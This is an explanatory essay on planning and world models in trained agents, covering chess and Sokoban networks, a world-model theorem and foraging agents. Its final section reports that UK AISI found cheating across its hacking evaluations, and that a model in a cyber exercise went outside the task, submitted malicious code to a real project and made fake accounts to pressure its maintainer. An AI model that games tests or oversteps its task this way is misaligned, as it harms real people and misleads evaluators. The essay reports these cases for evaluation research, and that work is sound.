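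In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where nothing has happened yet. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the best move was different. They then copied the activations of one square from the altered run into the original. Over 22,500 puzzles, copying the layer 10 activations of the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Among squares not directly involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration, copying the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50% into 37%.

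Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. A probe could identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The puzzles were a favourable sample, because the researchers kept only those that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended this work, finding information about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that the network considers more than one line of play. How far ahead the network looked depended strongly on the position.

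Leela is not a pure model-free agent, however. Its network learned by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier version had carried out, so it can't show that reward alone produces look-ahead. But it helps answer a question that MuZero's policy left open, which is whether a network trained on search results still looks ahead when the search is off. Leela's network does so at least in sharp tactical positions.

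Even then, the plan does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer of the same network would have chosen. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead still worked in these positions, and disrupting it made the correct move even less likely. But the last layers favour safe play, and most of the correct moves were sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to reduce the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

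On these puzzles, the search that supplies the network's training targets would have put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, on average, so the training objective does not explain the network's mistakes. Look-ahead had found the correct move and had some influence on the output, but a tendency that works well in most games outweighed it. The same may happen in Sokoban, where some of the box probe's apparent errors could reflect sound plans that the agent did not carry out.

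## Is the Sokoban network's computation a search?

The experiments on Sokoban agents show that the DRC's box plan causally affects what the agent does, but not how the network arrives at that plan. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished a plan from a search. They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. For example, a driver who follows memorised directions has a plan, but has not searched for it unless they compared routes before setting off.

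A network could also have a plan without searching, by producing a single route from a good rule of thumb and then refining it. If that route fails in an unfamiliar level, the network may be stuck with it, whereas a network that searches has alternatives.

### Plans that grow from both ends

Bush and colleagues made the case for search by decoding the planned box routes after successive passes through the network. In levels built for the purpose, some routes grew from a box towards a target. Others grew back from a target towards a box until the two pieces met. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it can save a lot of work. In an open room, a search that spreads ten steps in every direction covers 221 squares, while two searches that spread five steps each cover 122 in total.

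The network also extended several routes during the same pass. Most planning programs extend one at a time, but the DRC applies the same rule to every square at once, so extending several routes takes no more computation than extending one. Since the decoded plans also changed when a route was blocked or two boxes had the same target, Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent's method strongly resembles a parallel bidirectional search.

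They also removed the agent from the board. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some of these levels the routes later disappeared. This suggests that the network has a general procedure for connecting boxes to targets that can run without an agent.

The pictures can't show whether the network compares alternatives, because the probe outputs only one label per square. If the network represented both "right" and "down" on the same square, the picture would show only the stronger one.

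### Path channels and extension kernels

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the procedure in the weights of the same trained network they had studied in 2024. The conference version is called *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, after the main parts they found.

Each of the DRC network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is the map formed by one of these numbers across all squares, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected them all and classed 59 as path channels, which store future moves. Of these, 20 store the boxes' moves, 10 store the agent's moves and 29 combine several directions. In a "box right" channel, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Of the other 37 channels, 8 mainly mark targets, 8 carry the agent's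 next action and 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Suppose one box will soon move right across a square and another will later move down across it. A long-term "down" channel stores the later move while the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. After the first box crosses, the suppression ends and the later move transfers to the short-term "down" channel.

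The plan grows through kernels, which are small grids of weights that determine how a square and its eight neighbours in one channel affect another channel at the next update. Kernels applied to the picture of the board start short path segments leading away from boxes and towards targets. Other kernels extend a segment by one square in the same direction, either forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Others let a path turn by passing activation to a channel for another direction. These have smaller weights, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it.

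Targets and obstacles add negative values that stop a path from growing past them. The extension kernels carry negative values as well as positive ones, so a failure at one end of a path can spread back and erase the rest.

Finally, the short-term channels for different directions compete on each square. Each strengthens itself and weakens the others, so a small lead grows until one direction remains. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

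### A corridor with one dead end

In a simplified example, a box stands on square 1 of a short corridor, with squares 2 and 3 to its right and then a wall. A side passage leads down from square 2 through squares 4, 5, 6 and 7 to a target. The agent can always get behind the box to push it, and activation spreads one square per pass. The real network has several layers and can spread activation faster.

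| Pass | From the box | From the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Right" starts on square 1 | "Down" starts on square 7 |
| 1 | "Right" becomes strong on square 2, and "down" weak | "Down" reaches square 6 |
| 2 | "Right" reaches square 3 | "Down" reaches square 5 |
| 3 | The path runs into the wall, which produces a negative value | "Down" reaches square 4 |
| 4 | The negative value erases "right" on square 3 | "Down" grows stronger on square 2 |
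| 5 | The negative value erases "right" on square 2 | "Down" wins on square 2 |

At first the path continues straight through square 2 because the extension kernels favour straight lines. After the dead end erases "right" there, "down" replaces it and joins the two pieces. "Right" remains on square 1 because the turning kernels now connect it to the strong "down" on square 2. The finished plan is to push the box right once and then down five times.

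In this example, "right" and "down" compete on square 2, and the result depends on what has happened further along each branch. One partial route fails and the other remains, without the network ever comparing two finished routes. Whether this is a search depends largely on whether such a competition counts as evaluating plans.

### Testing the mechanism

To find where the network stores its long-term plan, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the older memory from chosen groups of channels. They replaced each group's activations with those the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting with a blank memory. The channels therefore held only what the network can compute in a single step.

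| Channels without older memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between the two groups of 37 is the fairest, and it shows that path channels matter about four times as much as the other group. The 10.5% fall is still too large to ignore, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the channels they could not label seem to help on harder levels. The experiment shows where the network stores its plan, but it can't show how the network made that plan, because a network that stored a single plan without searching could give the same result.

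The researchers also edited channels according to their labels and checked whether the agent took a different action as intended.

| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |

The next-action channels come just before the network's output, so their near-perfect scores are unsurprising. The result for box paths is more informative. Taufeeque and colleagues consider these edits more effective than their earlier probe edits, which had best-case scores of 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The improvement is clear for the agent's path, but the error ranges for boxes overlap. The new scores, like the best-case ones, count any alternative action as a success.

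Direct tests of erasing and competition give better evidence about whether the network searches. In a 20-by-20 level, the network extended a path backward from the target into a dead end, then erased it and found another route. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network stopped erasing the path and planned a route straight through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative values there also come from the competition between directions and from rules for avoiding deadlocks. The test measures changes inside the network, not in the agent's moves.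 It would also help to know how often editing another nearby square has the same effect. Even so, the 85.1% figure is good evidence that obstacles can erase planned paths.

To test the competition, the researchers used a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes were visible at first, but "down" soon won because of a slight difference in the weights. When they removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active. In 2024 they had found no evidence that the network represents several plans at once, but this level provides some, at least for routes of a single box.

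Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, developed similar parts. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 movement channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, the replication compared channels and weights and did not repeat the memory and erasing experiments. It also used the same design and game.

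The competition appears early in the original network's training, within the first 19 million of 2 billion steps. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a rapid transition, based on the measure

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" is the average weight between different directions. This equals +1 whenever the first is positive and the second negative, however small they are. With weights of 0.001 and −0.001 it is already 0.002 / 0.002 = 1. The jump from −1 to +1 therefore shows when the signs changed, while the weights themselves kept growing for much longer.

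### The search for plan values

If the network chose the best of several plans, one might expect its activations to contain a value for each plan. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such values and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate and evaluate several plans before selecting the best.

The researchers trained probes to predict the network's own estimate of future reward. Probes given a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in this estimate, and probes given one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers looked for signs that the single-square probes were detecting the values of different plans but found none. The whole-layer probes did almost as well when given only the average of each channel. Every step carries a penalty, so their predictions were probably based on the number of squares on the agent's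 planned path.

This is fairly weak evidence against search. The researchers trained the probes to reproduce one value for the whole board, so the training did not specifically require them to pick up the separate values of rejected routes.

The other negative result concerns A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly extends the partial solution estimated to lead to the shortest full solution. Taufeeque and colleagues used A* to solve the levels and counted how many positions it examined. This number was only weakly related to how many thinking steps the DRC needed. If the DRC worked like A*, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A* examined more positions.

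But a parallel search would not necessarily show this relationship. In the open room, spreading ten steps takes ten passes, though it covers 221 squares. The time a parallel search takes should therefore depend more on the route's length than on the number of positions examined. Levels that the DRC solved only with more thinking steps did tend to have longer solutions. The result counts against a step-by-step search like A*, but not against the parallel search Bush and colleagues proposed.

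In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues take a more positive view of values. They argue that the path activations are analogous to a value function, because the activations rise and fall with what happens along a path and determine which path wins. In the slides for their 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they more cautiously call this "sort of a value function".

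One of their own experiments gives reason for some caution. They built a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13, and set the network's starting memory so that each route was missing its last two squares. The network completed both routes and kept the longer one, which had arrived with a higher activation because it was extended in a straight line. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one.

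The extra six squares would add at least 0.6 in step penalties, so the network did not choose the route with the higher return. It chose whichever route connected first or most strongly. In ordinary play this usually favours short routes, because paths grow at a limited speed and shorter ones tend to connect sooner. This experiment is the most direct test of whether the network compares the worth of two complete routes, and the result suggests that it does not, although the experiment uses a single level and an artificial starting state.

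The network may still be searching. Breadth-first search, one of the simplest search algorithms, explores outwards one step at a time and stops at the first route that reaches the goal, so it finds a shortest route without scoring any finished route. The DRC does something similar, although it favours straight lines and erases paths that fail. The missing values are stronger evidence against a search like MuZero's, which compares estimated returns, than against search in general.

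A simpler network from earlier in the same line of research solves mazes with a similar method. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes this network, which was trained on small mazes with only one path between any two points. Judging by its output over successive passes, it marks dead ends as negative and the start and goal as positive, then spreads both marks along the corridors. The spreading stops at a junction until all but one of the branches have been filled. The path that remains positive is the solution. Because each maze has only one path to the goal, the network can find it by elimination, without choosing between two that work.

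The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer", but adds that it can optimise for only a very limited range of goals. Taufeeque and colleagues make a bolder claim for the DRC, presenting it as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The DRC is more capable than the maze network, because it chooses between workable routes and coordinates several boxes. But calling it a mesa-optimizer does not show how well it evaluates the consequences of a plan.

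### Larger levels

A general search procedure should keep working on larger boards, given enough time. The DRC's final layers only accept boards of the training size, 10 by 10 including the outer walls. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these layers with probes that read the next action from each square and combined the results. The replacement matched the original layers on 77.9% of moves in medium levels, so it probably made the agent play somewhat worse.

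On a varied collection of levels made for human players, this version solved 221 of the 486 levels that fitted within the original size and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. Some of the larger levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training boards. In most sets of levels, two to four thinking steps helped a little and adding more didn't help, although one level needed 128 steps.

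The researchers then built zig-zag levels, in which the agent has to push boxes through a series of vertical lanes. The network solved these levels up to 15 by 15 but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. The levels are long but simple, so a conventional search program would have few alternatives to consider and would just need to keep going.

The 2025 analysis attributes the problem to activation fading as a path grows. On large boards, the network could not extend a path beyond about 10 to 15 squares, and extra time doesn't help once the signal has faded. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of the blind-alley level, which it had previously failed at 30 by 30. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40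 level as 1.4, but the appendix describing the experiment gives 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere change chaotically.

The factor matters because its effect compounds over distance. If a path keeps 80% of its strength with each new square, it has 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% left after 10 squares and almost nothing after 40. Multiplying the 80% by 1.2 gives 96%, which leaves about 66% after 10 squares and 20% after 40. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 112%, so the signal grows with distance. The real network limits how large activations can become, but a path that keeps reinforcing itself would still be hard to erase.

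The repair is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers used their understanding of it to fix a failure. It also shows that the procedure is less general than a textbook search. A conventional program can store a long path as reliably as a short one, but the DRC's ability to do so depends on weights it learned on small boards.

### What each view can claim

Guez and colleagues define planning by behaviour, and under that definition the agent already counted as planning. The analysis of the network's computation explains why thinking steps help. They give paths time to grow, meet and disappear before the agent makes a move it can't undo.

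Bush and colleagues had the least evidence for their condition that an agent must evaluate its plans, and the erasing experiments strengthen their case considerably. The extension kernels encode where a push will move a box, and negative values from obstacles remove paths that cannot work. The network therefore checks whether a route is feasible, but there is little sign that it compares the returns from different routes.

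The DRC's kernels represent where actions lead, unlike the latent-state habit in the two-step task, so sceptics can no longer plausibly describe the network as a large set of stored reactions. They can still argue that it is an elaborate version of the heuristic that spreads distances out from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network handles each box separately and lacks the unified representation of a future board that a conventional Sokoban search would have.

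The network seems to search for routes for individual boxes. It is much less clear whether it searches over plans for the whole level, which is the harder part of Sokoban. Bush and colleagues' examples show the network resolving some conflicts between boxes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which an agent kept trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. The 2025 analysis also can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

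A useful next test would use levels in which every box has a clear route to a target, but the routes work only in one order. Researchers could put the boxes in unfamiliar arrangements, check whether the network rejects a bad order before the first push, and trace the cause. If a predicted conflict between boxes led the network to reject the order, as a wall leads it to reject a blocked path, that would be strong evidence that it searches over whole plans.

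## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

Researchers found a partial transition model in the Sokoban network only after examining its internals, so it would help to know in advance which agents must contain a model. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at its surroundings whenever it needs to has little use for an internal copy of them, so intelligent behaviour could come from fast loops between sensing and acting.

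*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that seems to contradict this. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can reconstruct the rules of its environment from the agent's choices alone.

In *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks objected to the kind of representation that AI researchers of the time took for granted, an objective model that tracks separate objects and matches the world one to one. A historical review with the same title quotes his later complaint that critics took him to reject every kind of representation. The theorem does not show that agents need the kind of model he objected to.

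### The assumptions and the error bound

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and rules that never change. The agent sees the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action.

A goal is a series of subgoals that the agent must achieve in order. The agent must achieve each subgoal either now, on the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer alternative series. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest series.

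The agent receives the goal as an input, and its choices are deterministic. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If δ = 0.2 and the best possible chance is 50%, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. The theorem does not depend on how the agent was built or trained.

By "world model", Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, an observer can recover an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

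|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3, the bound works out as follows.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.205 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

Making the goals 100 times deeper tightens the bound on the error by a factor of ten. A higher failure rate loosens the bound, but deep enough goals can compensate for any failure rate below 1. When the failure rate δ is small and the goal depth n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

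The bound is least informative about rare events. If P = 0.001, the bound for even a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times P. Such an agent could have almost no information about the event and still meet the theorem's conditions.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof describes a behavioural test. Suppose a lever opens a hatch 30% of the time, and an observer wants to infer that probability from the agent's behaviour. The observer gives the agent the goal of pressing either a green or a red button and then pulling the lever ten times. If the agent presses green, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most k times, and if it presses red, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than k times. The observer repeats the test with different values of k.

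| k | Chance of success with green | Chance of success with red | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Red |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Red |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Green |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Green |

A perfect agent switches from red to green at k = 3. The method subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of pulls, which gives an estimate of (3 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.25. The observer needs to see only the first button press, not the pulls. Repeating the test for every state, action and outcome gives the complete model.

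An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place, but not far from the right one. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the worse button only if that button has at least half the better button's chance of success. So it could switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, giving estimates between 0.15 and 0.35. With 1,000 pulls, the same agent would have to switch between k = 294 and k = 306, so the estimate would be within 0.01 of the true value.

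The observer can also use simpler goals, such as a choice between one success and a run of failures. With the same lever, the probability is 0.3 for one success, 0.343 for three failures in a row and 0.240 for four. A perfect agent therefore chooses three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. Only values of P between about 0.276 and 0.318 fit both choices. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that goals with just two alternatives of this kind are enough, and that the error then shrinks roughly as log n / n.

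### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also studied agents whose goals depend only on the state they reach immediately after their first action. They proved that an observer cannot derive a useful bound on any transition probability from the behaviour of such an agent, even a perfect one. The agent only has to pick the action most likely to work. If two levers work 30% and 20% of the time, it pulls the first, and it would do the same if they worked 90% and 80% of the time.

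With longer goals, the agent can place a bet with one action and then try another. Its bet then depends on whether a lever is more likely to work or fail, not just on whether it is better than a different lever.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of several amounts of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps. At a goal depth of 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced. At a depth of 600, it fell from 0.155 to 0.031. Deeper goals made little difference for the least experienced agents, presumably because their own estimates were poor.

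Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. The method still worked well on average, which suggests that competence at every goal matters more for the proof than in practice.

However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its exploration and used them to choose its actions. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model the researchers built in, but not that model-free training produces one.

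Goldie and Richens (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, provide more relevant evidence. They studied agents that learn values for many different reward functions, and proved that if the set of reward functions is rich enough, these values determine a unique, accurate world model. Running the usual value calculation backwards recovers the model. Suppose an action earns nothing itself and leads to a room worth 10 with probability p, and otherwise to a room worth 4. If an agent values the action at 5.8, without discounting, then 10p + 4(1 − p) = 5.8, so p = 0.3. An action with more possible outcomes requires more reward functions to supply enough equations.

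Agents trained on only a handful of reward functions encoded accurate dynamics in several simple tasks, including Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Goldie and Richens then trained new policies entirely inside the model they had extracted from a Reacher agent. These policies were nearly optimal on goals about the arm's speed, although the original agent had trained only on goals about its position. Value learning can therefore produce a usable model without anyone designing one, at least when the agent has learned several goals.

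### Information is not a mechanism

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An agent could learn by trial and error to press red when k is 2 or less and green when k is 3 or more, and store these answers in a table. An observer could still work out an estimate of 0.25 from the table, even though the agent only looks up its answer for each goal and never predicts what the lever will do.

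A table could cover the few goals used in the proof. But Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table could hardly cover every goal of the same depth. A very general agent would have to compute its answers, and consulting a model is an obvious way to do it. This is a good reason to expect such agents to use their models, but it rests on storage limits and is not part of the theorem.

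Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods. That conclusion is too strong if "model-free" describes how designers build and train an agent. If model-free training produces the necessary information anyway, designers may have less reason to add a model.

The ForageWorld agents do not meet the theorem's conditions. They have one fixed reward, and an observer cannot give them a new goal. They see only part of the arena, sample their actions from probabilities, and can die, after which no other state is reachable. The Sokoban agents see the whole board, but they also have a single goal, and a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out, so some states become unreachable. The theorem therefore did not predict the partial transition model that researchers found in the Sokoban network.

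Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of the state, but the extension requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the green and red buttons would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate without any information about the lever. The original claim that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model therefore depends on the agent being deterministic.

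Oddly, the goals in the extension to partial observability refer to the true state of the environment, even if the agent cannot see it. After placing its bet, an optimal agent can wander at random until it has tried the action often enough, and may succeed without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if time mattered, and that an agent whose goals concern only its observations may not need to know the underlying world. A ForageWorld agent has to find food before it starves, so the extension has little bearing on it.

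### Weaker and stronger senses of "world model"

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model in terms of a network's activations instead of its choices. In their basic sense, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read a simplified state of the world from its activations. For a robot vacuum cleaner, this state could be the robot's position on a floor plan. The paper then adds stricter conditions.

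| Type of world model | Additional condition |
|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read the same state from the input |
| Emergent | No equally simple function can read it from the output |
| Causal | It determines some aspect of the output |
| Causally complete | It determines the whole output |

Any of these can also be local, meaning it holds only in some situations. Li and colleagues suspect that researchers can hope to find only local models in general-purpose systems.

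Their example of a causal model is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive. Researchers could make the network generate positive or negative text by fixing that neuron at different values. The neuron does not determine each character, so the model is causal but not complete.

By these conditions, the standard ForageWorld agent's representation of its position is probably learned, because the few tiles in view do not show where the agent is in the arena. It does not count as emergent, because the agent was trained with the auxiliary objective. Nobody has yet shown that it is causal.

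Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, so a network could meet all their conditions and still be unable to predict what any action would do. Their definition is weaker in that respect than the one Richens and colleagues use, but stronger in its treatment of lookup tables. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicts boards perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, a table of choices counts as a model as long as an observer can recover the transition probabilities from it.

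Richens and colleagues reasonably object to probes because a probe trained on labelled examples may itself supply part of the world model. Their own method needs only the agent's choices, but an observer who applies it still does some calculation that the agent may never do. Neither method alone can therefore establish whether the agent consults a model.

### Foragers with and without a built-in model

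*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* makes an empirical case for explicit models. It compares DreamerV2, which learns a world model, with two model-free agents, PPO and R2D2. Each agent moves between two patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. The reward in a patch decays by about 1% per step, and the patch darkens as the reward falls. The agent must decide when to leave.

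The marginal value theorem gives the best time to leave a patch. The agent should maximise the total reward from one visit divided by the sum of the travel time and the number of steps in the patch. With this rate of decay, the best stay is about 24 steps when the patches are 3 squares apart and about 40 when they are 9 apart.

DreamerV2 left patches at close to the best time at all four distances between them, usually a little late. PPO stayed much too long, on average longest when the patches were closest together, which is when it should have left soonest. It also wandered between patches. R2D2 showed no sign of learning, so the researchers excluded it from the remaining comparisons. They conclude that efficient patch-leaving is driven by anticipation, not by reward maximisation alone.

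The comparison is not a fair test of that claim. The researchers trained each agent for only 1.5 million steps, ran each method three times and did not tune the settings. Model-based agents often learn from less experience, so a short training run favours them. The paper also lists a starting reward of 30 per step, while PPO's value-function updates were limited to 10, a setting that is sensitive to reward size. If those numbers are right, PPO may have had trouble learning accurate values for reasons unrelated to foraging.

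Leaving late also reduces reward only slightly. With patches 3 squares apart, an agent that stays 40 steps instead of 24 loses about 3% of its reward. An agent therefore gets a weak signal about when to leave, and needs a lot of experience or well-chosen settings to learn the exact time.

DreamerV2, like Dyna, uses its model only during training, so its success is not evidence of decision-time planning either. Its imagined sequences are 15 steps long, shorter than the best stay in a patch, so it relies on learned values for what happens later.

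Model-free agents can learn the task given more training. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022), Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues used MPO, a model-free method, to train 12 agents on a similar two-patch task in a simulated 3D world. Training lasted 120 million steps, 80 times as long as in the later study. The agents stayed longer when the patches were further apart, as the marginal value theorem predicts. On average they left 15.8 steps later than the theorem's optimum, but the theorem ignores discounting, which makes a distant fresh patch less attractive. After the researchers adjusted for each agent's discount factor, the average difference was 0.9 steps, with a standard error of 2.8.

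The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison of scores, but efficient patch-leaving evidently does not require a built-in world model. It may not require a learned one either. When Wispinski and colleagues examined one agent's recurrent network, they found units whose activity rose during a visit, and rose faster before early departures. When the patches were further apart, the activity rose higher before the agent left. This pattern resembles a simple process in which evidence for leaving builds up to a threshold, and similar activity appears in the brains of foraging monkeys. Wispinski and colleagues caution that the agent may not work this way, and they did not test whether changing the activity would change when the agent left. If it does work this way, the agent could decide when to leave without predicting what would happen next.

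## What this means for evaluating more capable agents

Most of the agents described so far learned a single game, with networks small enough for researchers to study closely. Evaluators now spend much of their effort on language-model agents, in which a large language model works through a task by writing text, running commands and reading the results. For these agents too, a score alone does not show whether the agent passed a test through skill or by cheating. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking abilities.

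### The same model with different scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that tests planning, memory and exploration by putting an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, but Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with a special test setup. The same model scored 70.3% in the standard setup of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

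Such a setup, or harness, is the software that connects the model to the environment and controls what the model keeps from earlier steps. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The special one is an adapter for OpenAI's models. The gap was even larger for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the lower score came from a run at maximum reasoning effort, so too little effort can't explain it.

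*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role, because a harness can't score anything without a capable model in it. Each score reflects both the model and the harness. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted one may be closer to what a model can do when a developer builds software around it. UK AISI found that raising limits on computing also changes both the measured capability of agents and how fast the best models appear to improve. The Sokoban agents showed a similar effect on a smaller scale when they solved more levels after a few thinking steps.

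ARC Prize also looked at how GPT-6 Astra got its score and found that the model writes a compact symbolic world model in its notes (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). In one environment, the notes listed the current level, a hub's orientation, the lengths of some mechanisms and what each control did. Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for years, welcomes the result but says the key question is how robust this ability is.

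Written notes are much easier to test than a hidden state. An evaluator could swap two controls in the notes and see which one the agent uses next. If it uses the wrong one, the notes are guiding its actions. If it uses the right one, it may be relying on something else, or it may have noticed the mistake.

A single-try score can also make a model look more dependable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. In every family, each of these models could get a right answer within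 four attempts, so they mostly lacked consistency rather than ability.

Small error rates add up quickly over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and mistakes are independent, it completes four steps without error about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and 50 steps only about 22% of the time. Real agents can often notice and correct mistakes, so these figures are pessimistic. The exam questions are also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. They used only single questions and answers so that the results would reflect the model and not its harness. The exam therefore can't measure how consistent an agent is over a long task.

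### Replaying a decision with changed facts

Repeated runs show how often an agent does something, but not why. To test an explanation, an evaluator can go back to the moment of a decision, change what the agent knows and let it continue. UK AISI did this after a serious incident in its own testing.

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's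 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas". The obvious explanation is that it mistook a real maintainer for part of the exercise. If so, better information should have stopped the attack.

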